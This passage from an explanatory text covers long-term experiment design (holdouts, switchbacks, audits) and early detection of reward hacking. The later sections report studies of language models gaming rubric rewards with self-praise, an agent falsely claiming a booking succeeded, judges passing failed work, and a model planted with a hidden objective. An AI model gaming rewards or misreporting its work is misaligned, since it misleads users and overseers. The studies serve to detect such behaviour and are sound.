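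Analysts must keep counting users after they leave. Suppose 1,000 users watch an average of 10 hours a month, and a new version drives away 100 light users who watched 1 hour each. The average among those who remain rises to 11 hours, although total viewing has fallen from 10,000 hours to 9,900.

Sigerson and colleagues list several long experiments in which the early result was misleading. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, users at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the control group. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout group's. Both changes would have failed a short test. At Pinterest, a badging feature raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

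The workshop's participants also said that changes to ranking on social media can take about a month to produce half of their final effect on daily active users. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week test would capture about 27% of the final effect and a three-month test about 88%.

Platforms keep holdouts, groups that see none of the changes under test, to measure the combined effect of many experiments. Some holdouts last for years. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how researchers came across Facebook's holdout and used it as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

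### Netflix in 2025

Netflix periodically runs a holdout of this cumulative kind. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received every improvement Netflix released. These included new model designs and new weights on the user actions that count in the reward.

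View hours rose by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. The effects stayed stable or grew over the 60 days, which makes a brief novelty effect unlikely. The experiment needed many subscribers because the gains were small. If subscribers' days with a play had a standard deviation of 75% of the average (an invented figure), detecting a 0.21% change would take 16 × 0.75² ÷ 0.0021² ≈ 2 million subscribers per group.

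Subscribers gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but gave them to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles, which they liked a little less than their first choices. An operator who watched only the share of played titles rated positively could have mistaken an improvement for a decline.

A cumulative holdout can also check the gains that individual teams claim. Netflix had tested each change separately before release. If ten changes had each shown a gain of 0.1%, the holdout should show a total gain of about 1%. A much smaller total would suggest that the company had chosen changes whose measured gains were inflated by chance, or that the changes reduced each other's effects.

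All six authors worked at Netflix. The paper reports engagement but not retention, and Netflix uses signals such as plays and ratings as proxies for whether members stay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gains in these proxies lasted for two months, but it doesn't show that more people kept their subscriptions.

### How Google measured ads blindness

Google used a different design to find out whether people were learning from its search ads to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, call this "ads blindness" and the opposite, a growing willingness to click, "ads sightedness". They explain the method in a blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

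Showing more advertisements immediately gives users more to click on, but over time it may make them less willing to click. A long A/B test measures both effects together. The slower effect is often much smaller, and the immediate one shifts with the season and with other updates to the system. The researchers found it practically impossible to remove those shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

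1. In the pre-period, both groups see the normal version, A. This checks that the groups behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, which usually lasted about three months, one group sees version B and the other continues with A.
3. In the post-period, both groups see A again.

Since both groups see the same version in the post-period, any remaining difference in clicks comes from what they saw earlier.

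The drawback is that analysts get no result until the treatment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added another group, which saw B for only one day at a time. Each day they drew its members at random from a large pool of users who normally saw A. Analysts could then compare people who had seen B for weeks with people who were seeing it almost for the first time. Both groups saw B that day, so the difference between them showed how much the first group had learned so far.

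After each of ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves were roughly exponential, with a common rate of learning.

In an invented example, the control group makes 10 advertisement clicks per 100 searches. Version B shows more advertisements and at first gets 11.5. After *t* days, users' willingness to click has fallen by 15% × (1 − e^(−*t*/60)), approaching 15% over time.

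| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Clicks per 100 searches | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 11.5 | +15% |
| 14 days | 3.1% | 11.1 | +11% |
| 90 days | 11.7% | 10.2 | +2% |
| Eventually | 15% | 9.8 | −2% |

A two-week A/B test shows a large gain, and a three-month test still shows a small one. The loss begins only after about four months. Analysts can forecast it by fitting a curve to the first three months of the daily comparison.

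At Google, the quality of the ads people had seen largely determined whether they became more or less willing to click on ads. Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that used ad quality to predict a change's long-term effect from short-term measures. They had few data points because each required a study of about three months. They also found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

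Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which advertisements appear, so that the ranking took account of each advertisement's long-term effect on users. On smartphones, where the long-term effects were strong, Google cut the number of advertisements by about 50% over two years. The blog post says this was good for both users and the business, but gives no revenue figures.

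Google identified users by cookies, which are small files in a browser, so people who deleted their cookies dropped out of the study. The researchers ran several checks and doubt that this explains the results. The design also can't show how advertisers respond, because Google randomly assigned users, not advertisers.

### When the system remembers too

If a recommender learns from each user, a post-period also reflects what the recommender has learned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged people to rest.

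Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and total use by 2.18%, so the campaign worsened the outcome it was meant to improve. After it ended, the platform no longer favoured these videos for either group, but the users who had seen the campaign kept using the platform more for several weeks. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which went on to show related videos to users who turned out to like celebrity videos more than it had estimated.

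The platform's logs support this explanation, because the mix of videos it showed these users also changed. But the users may also have formed a habit, and a plain comparison of the groups can't separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to train the recommender without data from the campaign week. Any remaining difference would come mainly from the users.

### Switchbacks and regional holdouts

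The two groups in a test sometimes affect each other. If a delivery service offers half its customers a faster courier, the other half may wait longer. A switchback test avoids this by giving everyone the same version at the same time and randomly choosing which version to use in each period.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, point out two difficulties with alternating between an old and a new version of a system to compare them. First, demand changes for other reasons, as when people buy umbrellas in the rainy season. Alternating many times evens this out. Second, one version can cause an effect that appears while the other is running, which is called carryover. For example, a customer might see a product under the old version and buy it under the new one.

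Carryover can reverse a result. Suppose a supermarket alternates weekly between its old stock-ordering tool and a new system. In the weeks it runs, the new system orders extra yoghurt and earns €300 more. In the following weeks, under the old tool, the supermarket throws away €400 of leftover yoghurt. The switchback would show an advantage of 300 + 400 = €700 a week for the new system, but if the supermarket used it all the time, it would be €100 a week worse off than with the old tool. The supermarket could leave a gap between periods and ignore the data from it. A week might be enough for yoghurt, but garden chairs that arrive in June and are written off in October would need a gap of four months.

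A regional holdout gives each region one version for the whole test, as eBay did with its advertisements. It suits effects that spread between people in the same place, such as word of mouth or competition for the same stock. The sample size is then the number of regions and not the number of customers. Rearranging the rule of thumb gives the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect:

effect = 4 × standard deviation ÷ √*n*

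If yearly profit growth has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across a company's 40 regions, a test with 20 regions per group can detect an effect as small as 4 × 5 ÷ √20 ≈ 4.5 points. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take 400 regions per group.

### Random audits

Sometimes nobody records the outcome. A customer-service system may log a conversation as "resolved" when the customer has given up. A company can find out whether customers' problems were solved by calling a random sample of them a week later.

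| | Marked "resolved" in the log | Resolved according to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 88% | 83% |
| New system | 92% | 77% |

In this invented case, the log shows a 4-point improvement, but the audit shows a 6-point decline. The company needs about 16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 700 calls per group to detect a 6-point difference reliably. That number is roughly the same whether the company handles 100,000 conversations a month or 10 million, so audits are relatively cheap for a large company.

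A company has to randomly choose which cases to audit, because a sample of complaints contains too many failures and a sample picked by staff contains too many interesting cases. It can still audit expensive decisions more often if it weights the results to correct for this. For example, if it audits one in ten large orders and one in 100 small ones, each small order in the sample should count ten times as much as each large one.

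An audit can't show what would have happened after a different decision. A bank can check whether approved borrowers repaid their loans, but it has no repayments to check for people it turned away. To learn about them, it would have to approve a small random share of the applications its system rejects, and would probably lose money on some of them. A supermarket can do something similar at less risk by ordering the quantity its old tool recommends for a random 1% of its orders.

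### A holdout that ages

Long holdouts are harder to interpret for a learned system because its performance depends on recent data. A film recommender frozen in January has no data on films released in June, so the performance gap between the frozen version and the current one widens even if the current design is no better.

Suppose a frozen recommender loses 0.1 points of retention a month because its data are out of date. The company changes the live recommender's reward, which lowers retention by 0.6 points. After ten months, the frozen version has lost 1 point and the live one 0.6. The holdout shows a gain of 0.4 points, although the new reward lowered retention.

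The company could end the holdout every few months and start another with different users, but each new holdout measures only the effect of changes made since it began. If the company introduced the harmful reward in March, both groups in a holdout that starts in June will have that reward, so comparing them can't reveal the harm.

The new version usually changes during the test, so the result reflects a whole sequence of versions, as Sigerson and colleagues note. Five good months followed by one bad month can still give a positive average, even though the version now running does harm.

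Retraining the old design on fresh data would keep it up to date, but if those data come from everyone, the new version will indirectly affect the holdout.

### Shared training data

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this influence "symbiosis bias". They found signs of it in a test on a global recommender that randomly assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms. One algorithm boosted recently published content, and the other was unchanged. Engagement with the boosted content also rose in some of the countries that used the unchanged algorithm, namely those whose viewing before the test had overlapped most with that of the treated countries. This probably happened because both algorithms learned from the same data.

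A holdout can hide harm when its model trains on data from users outside the holdout. Suppose a new reward pushes a recommender towards clickbait and lowers retention by 2 percentage points. The holdout keeps the old reward, but its model retrains on clicks from all users, 90% of whom see the new version. If the holdout's model picks up half of the shift towards clickbait and retention in the holdout falls by 1 point, the comparison shows a loss of 1 point instead of 2.

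Sharing data between the systems in an A/B test can even make the worse one look better. Suppose a platform has two new videos, with true click rates of 5% and 8%. A greedy system always shows the video with the better record, so after an unlucky start it may show the 5% video forever. A second system does the same, except that it picks a video at random 10% of the time. It soon identifies the better video and then averages 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 5% = 7.85%. If the two systems share data, the greedy one also learns from the random picks, so it shows the 8% video every time and wins by 8% to 7.85%. If the company then adopts the greedy system for everyone, the random picks stop, and the system may get stuck showing the worse of any new videos.

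Li and colleagues prove in a simplified model that shared data can make a test pick the wrong system. This happens when the worse system explores too little, but not when it explores too much. They also suggest that companies track overall performance while releasing a system gradually. If performance gets worse as the apparent winner receives more users, the test probably picked the wrong system. Their results are mathematical and don't show how often such reversals happen on real platforms.

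The obvious remedy is to train each model only on its own group's data. But less data makes most models worse, and in a 90/10 split the holdout's model would have a ninth as much as the other. Brennan and colleagues mention a fix from earlier research, which is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. They also study two further designs:

- Analysts sort similar users into clusters and assign whole clusters to one version. This works only as well as the clusters separate people with different tastes.
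- Analysts split the catalogue as well as the users, so that neither group sees the other's items. Both systems then have fewer items to recommend.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) suggests keeping the shared pool but weighting each data point by how likely it was to come from each group. Brennan and colleagues think those probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

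### Asking users

A company can also ask people whether the system is helping them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views.

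The study shows that engagement and stated preferences can disagree, but it doesn't show which better predicts whether people stay. Stated preferences can also be wrong. Users like flattering answers, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Asking customers about facts, such as whether they had to get in touch again, is probably more reliable than asking about their overall satisfaction.

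Survey results also depend on who replies. Suppose 80% of the old system's users and 70% of the new system's are satisfied, and satisfied users are twice as likely to reply. Among those who reply, 88.9% of the old system's users and 82.4% of the new system's are satisfied, so the measured difference is about 6.5 points instead of 10. A survey inside the product also misses everyone who has left, so a company should contact a random sample of all the users it originally assigned to each group.

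### A plan for the stock-ordering system

Suppose the invented supermarket chain has 400 shops, far fewer than the 6,400 per group it would need to detect a 1% change in annual margin by comparing shops directly. It can detect much smaller changes by comparing each shop's margin with that shop's margin in earlier years. If margins in successive years have a correlation of 0.95, the part that past margin doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 20% × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 6.2%, instead of 20%.

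The chain then has to decide how many shops get the new system. The table shows what each choice costs if the system would raise the chain's €100 million margin by 1% or lower it by 3%.

| Shops on the old tool | Shops on the new system | Smallest effect it can reliably detect | Gain missed at +1% | Loss at −3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1.8% | €0.50 million | €1.50 million |
| 100 | 300 | 2.0% | €0.25 million | €2.25 million |
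| 300 | 100 | 2.0% | €0.75 million | €0.75 million |

Before launch, the option in the last row is the most cautious, because the chain risks no more than €0.75 million in either case. If every shop already has the new system, the chain can return 100 randomly chosen shops to the old tool, which is the option in the second row.

For a new launch, the chain sorts its shops into 100 sets of four that are similar in size, location and past margin, and draws one shop from each set for the new system. It starts the test in February, before the garden furniture arrives, and runs it for a full year so that the result includes the October write-offs.

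The groups could still influence each other. Each planner should use only one tool, assigned at random, so that habits from one don't carry over to the other. Shops that share a planner are not fully independent, so the true margins of error will be somewhat wider than the table implies. The warehouse should reserve stock for each group, or large orders from one could empty the other's shelves. If the old tool follows fixed rules, it can't learn from the new system's data, but staff still have to keep its products and prices up to date.

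Sales records don't show whether a product failed to sell because the shelf was empty or because nobody wanted it, so staff check the shelves for 20 randomly chosen products in every shop each week. Auditors also follow 50 random orders a week from the new system, or 2,600 a year, until the shop has sold, cleared or thrown away the last item. If about 10% of these orders end in a write-off, the audit measures the write-off rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. It can also reveal losses booked to the wrong shop or season.

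The chain sets its decisions in advance:

- After four weeks, it looks at acceptance, planning hours and empty shelves, and fixes obvious faults. It draws no conclusion about margin.
- In November, it compares write-offs on summer goods. If they are much higher with the new system, it limits the size of seasonal orders and records the date, because the second part of the test then measures a different system.
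- After a year, it compares margins. The 95% confidence interval will be about 1.4 points either side of the estimate.

If the estimate is −3%, the interval runs from −4.4% to −1.6%, and the chain removes the system. If it is +1%, the interval runs from −0.4% to +2.4%. The chain can't be sure the system helps, but it can rule out a large loss. It could negotiate a lower licence fee, or extend the test for a second year before giving the system to the other 300 shops.

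## Can the problem be detected before outcome data arrive?

If the new system does harm, the supermarket chain loses money in every month of its year-long test. Managers would like a warning in the first few weeks, before anyone can count October's write-offs. Researchers have proposed several methods that need no outcome data at the time of checking. Some compare the system's results with a measure outside the reward, or its behaviour with that of an earlier version. Others use a second model to evaluate the system's work, or compare its internal objective with the one its designers intended.

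### Measures outside the reward

If a system's reward keeps climbing while a measure not used in training stalls or falls, the system may have learned to score well without doing better work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the grades a larger model gave its answers, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a feature they had chosen, such as certain words, phrases of blessing or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the grade without the bonus stalled or fell.

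Outside an experiment, nobody knows what the flaw is, so nobody can subtract the bonus. A separate test can still reveal the damage. The table gives the scores of models trained on health questions when tested on HealthBench, a set of such questions.

| Model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
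| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The reward rose in all three cases. However, the model achieved less than half of its expected gain with the bonus for certain words, showed almost no net change with the bonus for blessings, and got worse with the bonus for self-praise.

An outside test works only if it doesn't share the reward's flaw. In the same study, a model that learned to praise itself while training on instruction-following fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of that skill. But it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another language model compares answers, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge happened to favour the habits the model had picked up.

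Once engineers see that a measure is useful, they may want to add it to the reward, but it then loses much of its value as a check. Suppose a video service has 1,000 users, only 100 of whom ever complain, and a sensational video annoys one viewer in five. A recommender rewarded for clicks shows the video to everyone, which annoys 200 people and produces 20 complaints. The engineers then subtract complaints from the reward. The recommender responds by hiding the video from the 100 users who complain, which keeps more clicks than dropping it entirely. Complaints fall from 20 to zero, but the number of annoyed viewers falls only from 200 to 180. The same can happen more slowly if the team leaves the reward alone but rejects every new version that raises complaints.

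### Counter-metrics, secrecy and chance

Some teams pair each target with a counter-metric, a measure that should get worse if the target rises for a bad reason. Cursor's count of edits served as one when its coding agent began asking questions instead of attempting risky changes. The supermarket could pair acceptance with the share of recommendations that planners open and read before accepting them.

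The two measures must not be open to the same trick. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing about cheating if they can cheat in every test. Clicks and viewing time would likewise be a poor pair, because sensational videos can raise both.

Manheim also considers keeping metrics secret, choosing them after the work is done, and choosing them partly at random. People can't game a measure they don't know about, but they gradually learn what it is by seeing what earns rewards, and secrecy can make a scheme seem unfair. Choosing metrics afterwards delays feedback and lets managers favour whomever they like. The paper's argument is conceptual and concerns people and organisations, so it is not evidence about learned systems.

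A recommender can exploit a metric without being given its name, because it responds to whatever affects its reward or the choice of which versions to keep. A secret metric therefore has to stay out of both. Randomising the weights within the reward may achieve nothing. If clicks have a weight of 0.2 in half of the training updates and 0.8 in the other half, a system that can't distinguish the two halves and maximises its average reward will behave as if the weight were always 0.5.

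Random selection is more useful for deciding which measures to inspect. Suppose a company could collect 40 additional measures, and a harmful change would show up in four of them. If staff outside the product team draw five measures at random each month, they have a 43% chance of including at least one of the four in any given month, and an 81% chance over three months. The product team can't predict which measures will be drawn, and nobody has to collect all 40 every month. This assumes that some of the 40 measures respond to the harm.

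Manheim suggests reducing the pressure on a measure by setting a minimum standard instead of asking for the highest possible score. But a limit can become a target too. After regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. The same could happen with a guardrail that allows half a percentage point more empty shelves, if each version of a stock-ordering system gains sales by using up what remains of the allowance.

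### Narrowing output

A recommender that earns clicks in an easy way will often show more of the same thing. Pandey describes a system whose click rate stayed flat while people ended their sessions sooner and gave up scrolling more often. One to two weeks after the problem began, engineers measured how varied each session was and found the cause.

According to Pandey, variety falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does. The published simulation can't confirm this, because accuracy hardly falls in it. The simulation also shows that measures of variety can be unsteady. The repeat rate, which tracks how often the most common category recurs, jumped from 0.225 to 0.6 when the number of categories fell from 20 to 8. A week later it dropped to 0.3, which might have led an operator to think the problem was going away, although there were still only 8 categories.

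Another simulated signal is how often a tool returns incomplete data. This rate rose from 4% to 22% in the second stage of the simulation, while the accuracy on the dashboard fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. Missing data is easier to interpret than falling variety, since a customer may be happier with a narrower selection. Pandey warns that all the alarm thresholds are rules of thumb that each company would have to adjust using its own outcome data.

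### Distance from a trusted version

A more general approach is to keep an earlier, trusted version and measure how differently the new one behaves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) established this approach in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They trained systems of increasing size on nine flawed rewards. The true reward fell in five cases, suddenly in four of them.

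In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Small models learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disturbance. Models above a certain size instead left the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the waiting car made no progress. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this change. In most of the tasks where reward hacking occurred, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so an alarm set to detect a negative correlation would usually not have gone off.

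Pan and colleagues then tested whether detectors could identify the harmful systems without using the true reward. Each detector compared how likely the trusted system and the new one were to take each action in the same situations, and combined the differences into a suspicion score. A detector's performance is the chance that it gives a random harmful system a higher suspicion score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50%. The three detectors achieved between 45% and 89% on five tasks, and each fell below 60% on at least one.

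The detection scores depended heavily on the choice of statistic. In the pandemic simulation, the average of one distance scored 45%, while the gap between the smallest and largest values of another scored 88%. An operator would not have known in advance which to use. The samples were also small, at 10 to 23 systems per task, and one of the researchers labelled them all. The pandemic task had six harmful systems and seven acceptable ones, which gives 42 pairs of one harmful and one acceptable system, so the two scores correspond to 19 and 37 correctly ordered pairs. The paper adds that a detector used in training has to withstand a system that is learning to evade it.

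### Small differences that add up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains one weakness of these detectors. A system can choose nearly the same action as the trusted version every time and still produce a very different result. If a shop sells 100 tins a week and a new system orders 105, each order is only 5% too large, but after 40 weeks the shop has 200 extra tins. The problem is much easier to see by comparing the stock than by comparing the orders.

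They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward while the trusted system is in use. They say reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the trusted system. A disappointing gain therefore doesn't count as reward hacking.

In their insulin simulation, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less at each step saved money but took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The true reward fell from −72.6 with the trusted system to −599 after unrestricted training. A penalty on differences in actions brought it back only to about the starting level. A penalty on differences in how often the system reached each combination of blood sugar and dose raised it to −47.6. These are results at the best penalty strength, which the researchers identified using the true reward, and a company without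 outcome data could not do the same. (Pan and colleagues had used a similar simulation with the roles reversed, so that cost was the true reward and health the proxy. No measure of distance can settle which of these a hospital should care about.)

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) ÷ *r*

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the trusted system. Here *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward under that system, and *D* is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two systems spread their time over situations and actions.

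Suppose the supermarket's old tool places large orders 10% of the time and the new system 20%, with no other difference. *D* is then 0.2²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 − 1 ≈ 0.11. If the proxy rises by 0.3 standard deviations and *r* is 0.8, the true gain is at least (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations. If *r* is only 0.3, the lower limit is about −0.06, so a loss can't be ruled out. If the old tool never placed large orders, *D* is infinite and the formula gives no lower limit.

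This comes closer to a guarantee than any detector does, but it depends on *r*, which a company can learn only from past data that include the outcome. It also requires the true reward to be a sum of the values of single decisions. A year's margin may not be such a sum if one order affects how well another sells.

### When to stop training

Karwowski and colleagues use a similar assumption to decide when training should stop. Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward are known to be at most 30 degrees apart in their many-sided solid of possible behaviours. If the agent is moving at 40 degrees to the proxy's direction, it is at most 70 degrees from the true reward's direction. The true reward is still rising, because it rises whenever that angle is below 90 degrees. If the next face bends the agent's path to 65 degrees from the proxy's direction, the angle to the true reward's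 direction could be as much as 95 degrees, so the rule stops training because the true reward might start to fall.

Without the rule, the true reward fell from its peak in about a fifth of the experiments in artificial worlds. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, because it is designed for the worst direction that the guarantee allows. It doesn't give a company a way to establish the 30-degree limit. If the real angle is 50 degrees, training may continue after the outcome has started to get worse.

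### Later tests of detection

The work on distance and early stopping, from 2022 to 2024, used simulations or small language models. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automated detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The detectors found 81.7% of all reward hacking cases, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged involved reward hacking.

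The first of these figures would be lower where hacking is rarer. If one in five episodes in such a study involved hacking, the detectors would have raised false alarms on about 5.6% of the harmless episodes. In a company where only 20 of 1,000 episodes involve hacking, the same detectors would find 16 of them and raise about 55 false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct, and staff may soon stop investigating them.

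Hacking began at widely different times in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. They dated its start to the step at which two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the reward and the plain grade, and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. It began between steps 68 and 478 in six settings and did not appear in the other two. An inspection at step 100 would have come too early to detect it in four of those six.

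Hacking started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. In the instruction-following task, certain words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model did not exploit it until step 478. This makes monitoring harder, because reviewers are less likely to question a habit that often accompanies good work. Once hacking began, it spread quickly over the next 100 steps in five of the six settings.

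Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents read the training logs, which contained each prompt, answer and score. General-purpose agents often noticed the hacking but could not reliably tell when it had started. A company could still use such an agent to decide which logs a person should read. But to undo the damage, the company has to know which saved version came before the problem.

A system can also misbehave without moving far from its trusted version. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can adopt a flattering tone with almost no increase in KL divergence, the usual measure of that distance in language-model training. It describes tackling individual habits, such as long answers, as "whack-a-mole".

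### Language models as judges

Many companies use a language model to judge whether a system's work succeeded. The model can check every conversation on the day it happens, while human audits cover only a sample. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such judges mark failed work as successful.

The judges assessed attempts from τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent handles customers' requests to airlines and shops. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the database in the correct state. The judges read what the agent and customer wrote and what the agent's tools returned, but did not see the final database. Only 10 of the 62 attempts in the test had succeeded.

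| Judge | Failed attempts it passed | Successful attempts it passed | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0 of 52 | 10 of 10 | 16% |
| General instructions | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 18% |
| The same, with four marked examples | 17 of 52 | 3 of 10 | 32% |
| Criteria grounded in real results | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 13% |

The judge with general instructions passed 11 attempts, nine of which had failed, and rejected eight of the ten that had succeeded. It still looks accurate on a dashboard because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, leaving its pass rate of 18% close to the true success rate of 16%.

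The researchers grounded the criteria by giving a language model the cases the judge had got wrong and their true results, then asking it to rewrite the judge's instructions. They kept rewrites that did at least as well as earlier ones on separate cases. In one case, a booking tool returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge with general instructions accepted this claim, but the grounded judge detected that it was false.

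Quinn and colleagues describe the grounded judge as passing failed work about half as often as the other judge, but it passed six failures instead of nine, which is a third fewer. The judges disagreed on three attempts, and if they were equally accurate, all three disagreements would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. On WebShop, a shopping simulation, the grounded judge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failures and the other judge passed 23. The same 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge. A stronger judge could do much better, but the study did not test one.

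A judge this weak would be almost useless for tracking change. It passes 20% of successful requests (2/10) and 17.3% of failed ones (9/52), so the true success rate would have to rise by about 37 percentage points to raise the judge's pass rate by one point.

Even with a good judge, the pass rate can rise while the system gets worse, if the system also becomes more persuasive. In an invented example, a customer-service system solves 60% of problems, and the judge passes 90% of its successes and 10% of its failures, for a pass rate of 58%. A new version solves only 57% of problems but writes more confident closing messages, so the judge still passes 90% of its successes but now passes 25% of its failures. The pass rate rises to 62%. If the judge's verdicts are also used as the reward, training will favour such messages.

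Grounding still requires outcome data. The τ-bench criteria drew on 111 attempts with known results, 85 for rewriting the criteria and 26 for choosing among the rewrites. Collecting such results is feasible when a database shows immediately whether a booking exists. For garden chairs, the results that could ground a judge arrive in October, when they describe an older version of the system.

### Looking inside the model

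Two systems with different objectives can produce the same dashboard numbers. Suppose one stock-ordering system optimises for matching demand and another for producing orders similar to those planners have accepted before. In an ordinary week, customers buy 100 cartons of milk and planners have always accepted orders for 100, so both systems order 100. If a rival shop then closes and demand doubles, the first system orders 200 cartons while the second still orders 100.

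Data from ordinary weeks can't distinguish the two systems, however much of it the chain collects, because their outputs are identical. Engineers could expose the difference by feeding both systems an invented week with doubled demand. But this test works only for changes that somebody has imagined, and a system that has learned habits that serve many objectives may differ from what its designers intended in ways that nobody thinks to test. This is the practical concern about mesa-optimisers, whose internal objective may differ from the reward.

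The alternative is to look for the objective itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. The researchers had taught the model about flaws in the reward models that developers use for training, then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so its underlying objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Three teams had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and read its answers, and it failed.

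That is encouraging evidence that specialists can find a hidden objective, but the conditions were very different from routine business monitoring. The teams knew they were taking part in an audit, and the researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective. An objective that arises by accident may be vaguer and harder to recognise. Like the fourth team, most companies that buy a model through an online service have neither its parameters nor its training data.

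*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes attempts to automate parts of this work by monitoring the internal states of the trained model and the reward model. One method, the Cluster Separation Index, treats extreme outliers among these states as an early sign of reward hacking. Like a drift alarm, it can flag unusual behaviour, but an unusually good answer may also be an outlier.

An audit might not find the supermarket's problem either. If the system maximises only the four-week reward, it has no hidden objective. The auditors would report that it maximises sales less storage costs over four weeks, which the engineers already knew.

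### What the supermarket could know in June

Suppose the chain also tracks stock divided by weekly sales, and never includes this measure in the reward. In mid-June, a group of shops using the old tool has 600 garden chairs, and a similar group using the new system has 1,200. Each group sells 60 a week, so the old tool's shops have enough stock for 10 weeks and the new system's shops have enough for 20, but the season has only 16 weeks left.

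This measure would raise an alarm four months before the write-offs, and so would a comparison with the old tool's orders, because the new system ordered twice as many chairs. Acceptance would not raise an alarm if planners had approved the orders. A language model that judged each order by its written justification might well approve them too.

Whether the alarm is right depends on the weather and on what rivals do. Each chair earns €20 if a customer buys it and loses €30 if the chain writes it off. The last column shows what happens if the chain responds to the alarm by returning 240 of the 1,200 chairs to the supplier at no cost.

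| Chairs that customers want by October | Old tool | New system | New system after returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | €12,000 | €24,000 | €19,200 |
| 1,080 | €12,000 | €18,000 | €19,200 |
| 960 | €12,000 | €12,000 | €19,200 |
| 800 | €12,000 | €4,000 | €11,200 |

If the chain had expected to earn an extra €12,000, the rows show the full gain, half of it, no gain and a loss. The data available in June are the same in every row, so any detector or judge that uses only those data, however good, must give the same answer for all four. Sales from past summers would show which rows are more likely, but those are outcome data, like the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues need and the angle that Karwowski and colleagues need.

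The chain can still act on the alarm without knowing which row applies. Returning the 240 chairs costs it €4,800 if demand turns out to be very strong, but reduces the most it can lose compared with the old tool from €8,000 to €800.
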